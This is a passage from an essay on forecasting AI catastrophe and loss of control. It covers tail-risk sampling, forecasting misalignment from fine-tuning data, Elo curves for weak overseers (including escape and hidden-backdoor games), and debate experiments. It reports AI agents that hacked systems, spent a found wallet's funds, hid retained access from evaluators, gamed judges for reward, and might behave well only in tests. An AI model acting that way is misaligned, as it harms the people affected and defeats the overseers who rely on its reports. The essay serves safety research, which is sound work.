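Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version does so half the time. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. On average, each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original and so counts for 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original would have only about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

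Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then partly removing the difference while the model is answering. This weakens its tendency to refuse. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights dominate the estimate. To prevent this, they blend the two models' word probabilities or let the original take over after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

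This requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes related estimates without such access for ten open models and two frontier ones. Its estimates concern replies that use extreme amounts of computing resources. Both approaches also depend on a human or automated judge that can recognise a bad answer. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that their AI judge fails to detect.

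Once testers have the risk of each query, they can calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries will have a risk above some threshold τ:

P(worst of n exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)<sup>n</sup>

F(τ), estimated from the test set, is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ. If 99.9% of test queries have a risk of 10% or less, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries has a risk above 10% is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%.

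Angell and colleagues checked the formula on 309 harmful requests, each of which another AI model had reworded in 25 ways, giving 7,725 queries. Rewording alone raised the risk of one request to the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. They used a random 30% of the queries to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were close at several thresholds. This was a fairly easy test, however, because a random split puts some wordings of nearly every request in both parts. Predicting the worst of a set of entirely new requests would be harder.

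The formula can't extrapolate beyond the worst query in the test set. If no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1, and the predicted chance is zero no matter how many new queries there are. Jones and colleagues' line does extrapolate, but only by assuming that the tail stays straight. The two methods work well together, since testers can estimate the probabilities with importance sampling and then fit the line to them.

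### Forecasting from the training data

These methods need a finished model, which already contains any flaws from training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures before training. They study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on examples with a narrow flaw can cause broader misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained on flattering business advice might become more willing to deceive people about other things.

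Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a given failure. To find the answers, Chen and colleagues tested the models before and after fine-tuning, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure and asking each one 20 times. In one test question, a user proposes to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four replies praises the idea. The outcome is "yes" if the model chooses bad replies significantly more often after fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than its usual drift after training on harmless material, such as facts about astronomy.

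The final test has 426 cases, pairing the five most capable models with datasets the forecaster hasn't learned from. The failure increased in 95 cases (22%). Holding back the strongest models imitates a developer's situation, where they must forecast a stronger model's behavior from experience with weaker ones.

The best forecaster combines four numbers:

- α, how often this failure increased in past fine-tuning;
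- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure;
- B, the highest γ for any failure, which shows how strongly the dataset encourages misbehaviour in general;
- b, how often the model already chooses the bad reply.

An AI agent reads the dataset and writes a report, and another model uses the report to score γ. With each number measured in standard deviations from its average, the log-odds of an increase are:

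−1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

An average case therefore has a probability of 12%. Raising γ and B together by one standard deviation takes it to 48%. If the failure is also one that rarely increases, with α one standard deviation below average, the probability falls back to 26%. (The minus sign on γ doesn't mean that a coherent push lowers the risk. It arises because γ and B overlap so much, and the forecaster does just as well without γ.)

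In the table below, the ranking score is the chance that a forecaster gives a random "yes" case a higher probability than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. A lower Brier score is better.

| Forecaster | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 25%, the rate in the training cases | 0.500 | 0.174 |
| The model that is about to be fine-tuned | 0.448 | not given |
| Leading AI models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | not given |
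| An open model fine-tuned on past cases | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| The past rate of each failure alone (α) | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Leading AI models, shown how weaker models turned out | 0.72 to 0.76 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| The four-number formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that predicting 25% every time would have earned a better Brier score. The past rate alone did better than any leading model asked directly, so it is a sensible starting point. But it can't help a developer choose between datasets, because a given failure has the same past rate for every dataset. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within a single kind of failure, the past rate scored exactly 0.5 and the full formula 0.79.

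The formula is much weaker at predicting how a particular model will react to a dataset, so it gives forecasters little help in judging whether the next model will be worse than the last on the same data. Three of its four numbers don't depend on the model, so it mostly measures how hazardous a dataset is. Yet differences in how particular models reacted to particular datasets may account for up to 40% of the variation in the training cases.

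Multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy for what a model does in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, and the resulting models chose fewer bad replies. But in 1,500 longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, they couldn't distinguish the benefit from chance. Even on the multiple-choice questions, removing an equal number of examples at random worked better for GPT-4.1. They also tested only fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples at a time, not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

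### Which assumptions break for a superintelligence

All these forecasts assume one or more of three things: that real use resembles the tests, that the model doesn't choose when to fail, and that the next model resembles the last. For ordinary chatbots, real use can resemble the tests quite closely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with one of OpenAI's models, had its successor write the next reply, and compared the rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Most of the 60 forecasts, which covered three releases, were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, changes in what users asked caused little of the error. With a perfect copy of the real software environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

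Even here, the rarest failures cannot be detected. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 cases in a billion uses.

People would give a superintelligence work that they couldn't give to any earlier system, so past conversations would be a poor sample of its tasks. It would also shape its own inputs. An agent running a company for a year decides what to read and whom to contact, and each decision changes the situations it meets later. One of those situations might be a real opportunity to take control of the computers it runs on. Testers can't safely offer such an opportunity, so test sets would lack this rare input.

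The extreme value methods also assume that each query has a fixed probability of producing a failure. But a system that can recognise tests might behave well in all of them and wait for an opportunity to misbehave. Its elicitation probabilities would then be close to zero for every test query, and the ten highest wouldn't show what it would do when the opportunity came. More precise estimates wouldn't help. Importance sampling weights correct for whatever the unsafe version does, so testers would learn correctly that the system almost never misbehaves in the test, but not how it would behave elsewhere.

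Failures would no longer be independent either. If 300,000 failures are scattered at random over a billion uses, people can notice the early ones and fix the cause. But if a million copies of one system are all waiting for the same signal, they could all fail at once, with no earlier failures for people to notice.

The possibility that a system chooses when to fail can easily dominate a forecast. Suppose a forecaster uses tail estimates to put the chance of disaster at one in a million if the system doesn't do this. She thinks there is a 5% chance that it does, and a 20% chance of disaster in that case. Her overall estimate is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the case where the system chooses when to fail. Additional ordinary tests would barely lower that estimate, so she would learn more from evidence about whether the system can recognise tests and would act on that knowledge.

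The assumption that the next model resembles the last held fairly well for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues' simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But it predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

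A single generation can also bring a much larger change. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the step to a superintelligence would be far greater. AlignmentForecastBench tests forecasts in the right direction, from weaker models to stronger ones, but its five strongest models are GPT-4.1 and four open models, all well below today's best. Researchers could repeat the test with increasingly large capability gaps between the models a forecaster learns from and the models it predicts. If the ranking score fell quickly towards 0.5 as the gap grew, researchers would have little reason to trust such forecasts for a superintelligence. If it stayed near 0.8, the forecasts would deserve more weight, though researchers still couldn't test them on models more capable than the best that exists.

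## Forecasting oversight of systems stronger than the overseer

Nobody can test an overseer on a superintelligence, but researchers can already have a weak AI model oversee a stronger one and record how often it succeeds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses such results to draw curves that a forecaster can extend to wider gaps in ability. The paper treats oversight as a game, which the overseer wins if, for example, it spots the fault that another model has hidden in a program.

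### How the curves work

Each player gets an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(S − O)/400</sup>)

If the overseer and the system it oversees have equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind, and 9% if it is 400 points behind. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) interprets 400 points as the gain from making ten times as many independent attempts. If one player makes ten attempts at a task, an equally skilled player makes one, and the best attempt wins, the first player wins 10 times out of 11.

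Engels and colleagues give each model two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to get past it, because a model may be better at one role than the other. They then relate both ratings to the model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

Engels and colleagues expect a graph of a model's game rating against its general ability to be a sloping line between two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points to the game rating, until the model plays as well as possible and further ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, where the strongest models had discovered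 the winning strategy.

For the oversight games, they fitted the curves in four steps:

1. Play every overseer against every system and record how often the overseer wins.
2. Find the ratings that best explain those win rates under the Elo formula.
3. Plot the ratings against general ability and fit four lines: one with no plateau, one with a lower plateau, one with an upper plateau and one with both.
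4. Keep the line with the lowest value of 2(k − log L), where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under that line.

The last step guards against unnecessary detail by including a plateau only if the parameter it adds raises log L by more than 1. But if all the models tested are too weak to reach the upper plateau, the method will not detect it, and the forecast line will keep rising however far it is extended.

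### The four games

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer, after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden Mafia member, as a group of five villagers who talk and vote | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
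| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault | Both sides improve, the hiders faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | Overseers improve, the escaping AI doesn't | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the results for the other three games, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, an overseer who played at random would almost never win. More encouragingly, stronger judges in Debate were right more often, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. This held on three of the four sets of questions that Engels and colleagues tried. On the fourth, neither the judge's strength nor the debater's made much difference.

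In a forecast about superintelligence, how quickly each side's oversight score rises with general ability matters more than today's win rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers now lead equally able systems by 200 Elo points, but that each added point of general ability raises the overseers' score by only 0.6 points and the systems' score by 1. Once both sides have gained 500 points of general ability, the lead is gone. After 1,000 points, overseers are 200 points behind and win only 24% of their games against equally able systems.

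In Backdoor Code, the systems do have the steeper slope, but this may not last. Stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect. Once nearly all the faults work, models can't improve much more in this way, so the line should flatten unless they also get better at concealment.

### Nested oversight

When a gap is too wide for one overseer, developers could divide it into steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success. (The success rates in the table above assume the best number of steps for each game.)

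The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that the total gap in general ability is 1,200 points, split evenly, and that the chance of success at a step with a gap of g points is:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(g − 800)/400</sup>)

The 800 is a built-in advantage for the overseer, which would win 100 times out of 101 against a system of equal general ability.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
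|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 400 | 90.9% | 75% |
| 7 | 171 | 97.4% | 83% |
| 12 | 100 | 98.3% | 81% |
| 100 | 12 | 98.9% | 34% |

Adding steps makes each one safer because the gap is smaller, but it also adds another chance to fail, since the overseer would fail about 1% of the time even with no gap. Adding steps lowers the chain's overall chance of failure up to seven steps and raises it after that. When failures are rare, a chain of n steps fails with a probability of roughly n × 10<sup>(1,200/n − 800)/400</sup>, which is lowest when n is 1,200 × ln 10 / 400, or about 6.9.

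The decline after seven steps depends on the assumption that the steps succeed or fail independently. If one common cause made all the steps succeed or fail together, the chain would be as reliable as a single step (98.3% with twelve steps and 98.9% with a hundred), and adding steps would never hurt. Real chains could also be less reliable than independent ones. A model might pass its check with a slight blind spot that makes it worse at checking its successor, which then passes with a larger one. Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink.

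The result is even more sensitive to the overseer's advantage. If the advantage is 400 points rather than 800, the best chain has six steps and succeeds only 19% of the time. A forecaster who thought the two values equally likely would give a seven-step chain about a 51% chance of success, and would learn much more by measuring the advantage than by finding the best number of steps.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the whole process, for instance with each new generation of systems. If each run has an independent 83% chance of success, the chance that every run succeeds falls below half by the fourth. A process that is very likely to work once may therefore be inadequate for permanent use.

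### Later experiments with weak overseers

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on hard coding and logic problems. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, the judge also heard from a critic, played by the same stronger model, which could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge's score, from 0 to 100, is the average of how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

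The Elo gaps in the table come from a rough conversion that isn't in their paper. It treats the problems as an opponent that both models face, so each gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two models' odds of solving a problem.

| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Approximate gap | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% and 12.5% | 430 | +14.0 |
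| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% and 28.8% | 230 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% and 52.0% | 95 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% and 65.2% | 70 | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% and 59.0% | 65 | +1.4 |

The gap alone doesn't explain these results, because the three coding pairs have similar gaps and the critic helped in only one. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

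Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, which makes this a less demanding test than a debate between committed opponents. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a LessWrong post about the work, raised this objection, and the researchers accepted it.

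The models in these experiments weren't trained to persuade the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model this way. They gave it difficult mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct, even if the answer was wrong. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to win approval for wrong answers.

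When the same model also played a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training with the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak, since a developer without the true answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

These results fit the judges' curve for Debate but not the debaters'. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, its verdicts got worse faster, as the rising curve for judges would suggest, though an extra round of debate made up for much of this. But the debaters' curve wasn't flat under training. In early trials without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every time, and Kenton and colleagues think misleading the judge is the default unless the rules prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges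 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that models trained against an AI judge learned to produce answers that misled other strong judges too.

Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to deceive, so their curves leave out the effect of such training. A model's skill against a particular judge can rise a lot while its general ability barely changes. The DeepMind experiment also covered only a narrow gap, since by the same rough conversion the model trained with a critic peaked at about 70 points above its judge.

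Another group of experiments tests whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher without copying the teacher's mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting known methods. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code.

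The two models were the same throughout, so the score rose from 0.23 to 0.97 because of the choice of method, not because the gap between the models changed. A forecaster who extends a curve fitted with 2025 methods could therefore be much too pessimistic. But the agents could check their progress against the correct answers as often as they liked, which nobody could do when overseeing a superintelligence on problems that people can't solve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also tried one of the agents' better methods on a much larger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

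### Extending the curves to superintelligence

The success rates at a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues used 14 models with Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no overseer in their games faced a system more than 274 points above it. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest systems beat the weakest overseers only slightly more than half the time. The 10.0% estimate for that game comes from extending the fitted lines and assuming that neither levels off.

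The models are also old. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o. The leading models are now trained to reason at length before answering, but none of the models in the games was. If that training helps overseers and the systems they oversee by different amounts, the slopes will have changed.

A superintelligence may not have a meaningful place on the horizontal axis. To be 1,200 points above another model on Chatbot Arena, a system would need people to prefer its answers in 1,000 out of 1,001 comparisons. Differences in taste would probably prevent this however capable the system was, and voters can't reliably favor better answers they can't recognize as better. Its Arena rating could therefore stop rising while its ability to get past an overseer kept growing.

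The games also don't closely resemble real oversight. In Wargames, the AI describes an escape and a third model decides whether it would have worked, so the AI might win with a convincing plan that it couldn't carry out. The programs in Backdoor Code are short, and the hidden faults are often obvious to people. The questions in Debate have known answers, as do the problems in the later experiments by Elasky, Kenton and their colleagues. Much of the work that people would want a superintelligence to do, such as planning research or advising a government, has no answer key. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones in such work.

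The first overseer in a chain could also be a person, but these curves don't include ratings for people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the people who were most confident in their verdicts on manipulated debates were right less than half the time, and those who reported more experience did no better.

Overseers and the systems they check may also make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones. A weak overseer might therefore reject good work as well as accept bad work.

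Shared mistakes are most harmful when several overseers check the same system. If three overseers each miss 20% of faults independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of faults. But if none of them can detect 10% of faults, together they will miss at least that many. Each overseer could have the same 20% miss rate in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to know how often they miss the same fault.

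### Using the curves anyway

Despite these problems, some evidence suggests that Elo ratings can be extrapolated. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted curves for AI agents that play two video games, then predicted the ratings of agents trained with ten times more computing power than any in the fitted data. The implied win rates were off by only about 6%, and Elo ratings extrapolated much better than the agents' average game scores. But those agents were learning fixed games and had no overseer to deceive.

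The curves can also help a developer choose between two methods of oversight. The developer can measure all four slopes and prefer the method in which overseers gain more from general ability than the systems they check do. That choice could be right even if both estimated success rates are badly wrong. Engels and colleagues suggest that, with more realistic games, the calculation could estimate the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI. It can't yet, because losing one of these games is very different from losing control. The calculation also can't predict whether good methods will arrive in time, which requires a model of the race between capability and oversight research.

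Researchers could test the curves fairly cheaply by fitting them to the weaker half of today's models, predicting how often those models would catch the stronger half, and then running the games. If the errors stayed small as the gap widened from 100 to 300 points, a forecaster could reasonably use the curves for the next generation or two. If the errors grew with the gap, or if the systems did much better after training against a particular overseer, the forecaster should give the curves little weight even at a gap of 400 points.

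## Setting a starting probability without precedents

Most forecasts start from a base rate, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the case. Nobody has tried to control a superintelligence, so there are no cases to count. When cases are scarce, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened S times in T trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at

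(S + 1) / (T + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. With no trials, it gives 1/2, which only repeats that assumption. The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts as a trial. If she asks whether people will keep control of the first superintelligence for two years and treats the two years as one trial, the rule gives 1/2. If she treats each year as a trial, it gives 1/2 for the first year and 2/3 for the second if control lasts through the first, so the probability for both years is 1/3.

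She could count years of AI research instead. There has been no catastrophic loss of control in about 70 years, so the chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. Since no program of 1970 could have escaped its operators, she might count only the last three years or so, when agents have been capable of long tasks on their own. The chance is then 1/5, or 20%, which is 14 times higher, though the facts are the same.

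### Repairing the rule

The unit of time also affects the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a second quiet decade is 2/3 when counting in decades and 11/21, or 52%, when counting in years. They recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing happens in the next t years is 1 / (1 + t/T).

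*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* describes a more serious fault, which is that the rule nearly always overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it starts them at 50%. It would have given nuclear war a 50% chance in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. The proposed repair is to choose a sensible probability for the first year, 1/M, and use 1 / (N + M) after N quiet years. (The post's own formula has an extra 2 in the denominator, which hardly matters when M is large.)

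The biologist J. B. S. Haldane changed the rule in another way, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* explains, by assigning a nonzero probability to a pattern never breaking. For an event that hasn't happened in N years, his formula gives a probability of 1 / (N + 2)² that it will happen in the next year.

| Rule | Chance next year, after no quiet years | After 3 | After 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
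| Laplace, counting in years | 50% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Sevilla and Erdil | no answer | 25% | 1.4% |
| Haldane | 25% | 4% | 0.02% |
| First-year chance set at 1% | 1% | 0.97% | 0.59% |

The bottom row hardly depends on the starting date, but only because the forecaster chose the 1% herself. A 2021 Open Philanthropy report used a rule of this kind to forecast AGI, with four inputs chosen by common sense and reference classes. Its central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%, even though there were decades of failed attempts to draw on.

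All four rules also assume that the probability stays the same from year to year. One reader of the *Limitations* post objected that technology improves, so later trials are more likely to succeed. The same objection applies to failures of control. A year without such a failure among today's agents is weak evidence about a year with a system far more capable than its overseers.

### Candidate reference classes

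For ordinary questions, the choice of reference class often matters little. *Base rates and reference classes* uses the example of whether Joe Biden, then 288 days into his presidency, would complete his term. Presidents had completed 84% of all terms and 92% of those that had reached day 288. Death rates for men his age implied an 85% chance that he would complete his. Reference classes for controlling a superintelligence give estimates that differ much more.

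Cases in which less capable agents govern more capable ones seem closest to the question. More intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that this precedent swayed the forecasters most worried about AI. However, no other species designed or tested human beings, whereas people design AI systems and can test them before release. Human society offers better precedents. Shareholders hire managers who know the business better than they do, ministers command generals, and the less capable party can usually dismiss the more capable one. But here the gap in ability is small, and the managers and generals are people who need salaries, fear prison and can't copy themselves. The forecaster has to decide whether the size of the gap matters more than the power to choose and test the agent.

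Hazardous technologies, such as reactors, airliners and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, share other features with advanced AI. Companies and governments want to use them before anyone fully understands them, and they fail in ways their designers didn't foresee. A forecaster can use their long records to calculate accidents per year of operation. But an advanced AI, unlike a reactor, might search for gaps in its own safety procedures. Engineers also made these technologies safe partly by studying accidents, which is possible only if somebody survives. The record of the early years is therefore a better guide to the risk from AI than today's low accident rates.

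A forecaster can also treat control as a hard research problem with a deadline and ask how often researchers have solved such problems in time. After the 2022 London meeting where people guessed when alignment would be solved, someone proposed building this reference class from grant records. The forecaster would find a category of American government research grants that resembles alignment in funding and in how mathematical or applied the work is, then record each project's outcome and how long it took. A single grant corresponds to one sub-question, such as working out the details of debate. To estimate the chance of success for the whole field, the forecaster would also need to know how much projects in a field tend to succeed or fail together. If control needs three such projects and each has a 40% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 6.4% if they are independent and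 40% if they always succeed or fail together.

The organisers of the meeting planned something similar for mathematics, using the time from the statement of a problem to its solution. Such data mislead if they include only solved problems. Suppose that five of ten problems were solved within 50 years, in an average of 20, and the other five are still open after 50. The solved problems alone suggest that a solution takes about 20 years, but the chance of one within 50 years is only one half. Nearly all past solutions also came without AI, which may shorten the times for problems whose answers are easy to check.

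Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a rough figure for this class too. If researchers have worked on control since about 2000 without solving it, the chance that they solve it in the next ten years is 10 / (26 + 10), or 28%. If the forecaster measures work in researcher-years and expects three times as much in the next decade as in all previous years, the chance is 75%. Both figures estimate whether a method would be ready in time, but not whether it would control a superintelligence.

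### Mixing the classes

No reference class is clearly right, so a forecaster can weight each class's estimate by her probability that the class is the best guide, then add up the weighted estimates. All the numbers below are invented.

| Reference class | Chance of losing control | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker species facing stronger ones | 90% | 0.2 | 18 points |
| Organisations that employ experts | 5% | 0.2 | 1 point |
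| Hazardous technologies in their early years | 10% | 0.3 | 3 points |
| Research problems with a deadline | 60% | 0.3 | 18 points |
| Total | | 1.0 | 40% |

The high figures account for most of the total. If careful work on accident records cut the 10% to 1%, the total would fall by less than 3 points. If she moved a tenth of the weight from species to organisations, it would fall by 8.5 points. Research on the weights is therefore more valuable than more exact base rates, but she has the least evidence for the weights. She should probably keep some weight for the possibility that none of these classes is any guide, and she would need another source for the probability in that case.

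The *Limitations* post recommends the same procedure for uncertain starting dates. If a forecaster gives equal weight to a starting date 70 years ago and one three years ago, and the event hasn't happened since either, Laplace's rule gives an average probability of 10.7% for the next year. The post adds that forecasters can shift weight towards the dates whose predictions gave later events the highest probability, and they can do the same with reference classes.

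### Precursors

A precursor is a smaller failure that shares part of the causal path of a catastrophic one. American nuclear regulators study such malfunctions by estimating how likely each one was to damage the reactor core. This lets them learn about meltdowns without waiting for many to happen.

In 2026 developers disclosed a series of cases in which their agents accessed outside systems without permission. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, investigators at Hugging Face believe the agent was looking for the answers to its test. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes other cases. One model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it, reasoning that the owner had abandoned the funds. Another entered an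 organisation's internal system, kept its access after its changes had been undone, and didn't tell its evaluators. In Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of its models was very hard to dissuade from an attack, even when told that it was dealing with real people.

In these cases, agents acted without permission, escaped containment, hid what they had done and persisted after correction, which are all steps toward a catastrophic loss of control. As far as anyone has disclosed, people could still shut the agents down every time. The cause is disputed, and it matters for a forecast. Critics quoted by Associated Press blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies. If they are right, better security would prevent most of them. If the agents' willingness to break rules is the larger cause, better security would help less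 as agents got better at defeating it.

Laplace's rule doesn't help here. After N harmless incidents, it gives a probability of N / (2N + 1) that at least one of the next N will be catastrophic, which is about one half whether N is 27 or 20,000. A forecaster instead has to estimate how much further each incident would have had to go to become a catastrophe. If three more safeguards stood between a typical incident and disaster, and each fails independently one time in ten, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 per incident, or about 8% in a year with 80 incidents. If one weakness defeats all three safeguards together, the chance per incident is closer to 1 in 10, and disaster within the year is nearly certain. Since there has been no disaster, the forecaster can reject the assumption of a shared weakness for today's agents, but not for much more capable ones.

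She can also use incidents to check safeguards separately. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, alleges that on September 20 the company detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically. If that is true, detection worked but shutdown was slow, which a forecast that treated them as one safeguard would have missed.

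### What ten runs in 122 can support

Most incidents come without a denominator, because nobody knows how many times agents could have misbehaved and didn't. The cyber test in which the UK AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people is an exception. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. For a rate p observed in n runs, the 95% interval is

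(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With these numbers, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14%.

That calculation wrongly assumes that the 122 runs were independent and equally likely to produce the event. The event occurred in 9 of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the other five models' 44, so a different mix of models would have produced a different overall rate. The runs were also linked, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts. If the 122 runs held only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to 3–21%.

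The test conditions further limit the conclusions. AISI left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the rate doesn't apply to commercial models. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against people. The challenge was also very hard. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

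So a forecaster can conclude that safety training doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour, and that one model was probably much more prone to it than another in the same test, but not that 8% of agents are dangerous or that a superintelligence would stay within its limits 92% of the time. A volunteer stopped the most serious attempt, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public project, by reading the code and rejecting it.

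Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers also found such cases in July. This makes it less likely that AISI's findings came from a fluke in its equipment, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

### Forecasts from incident databases

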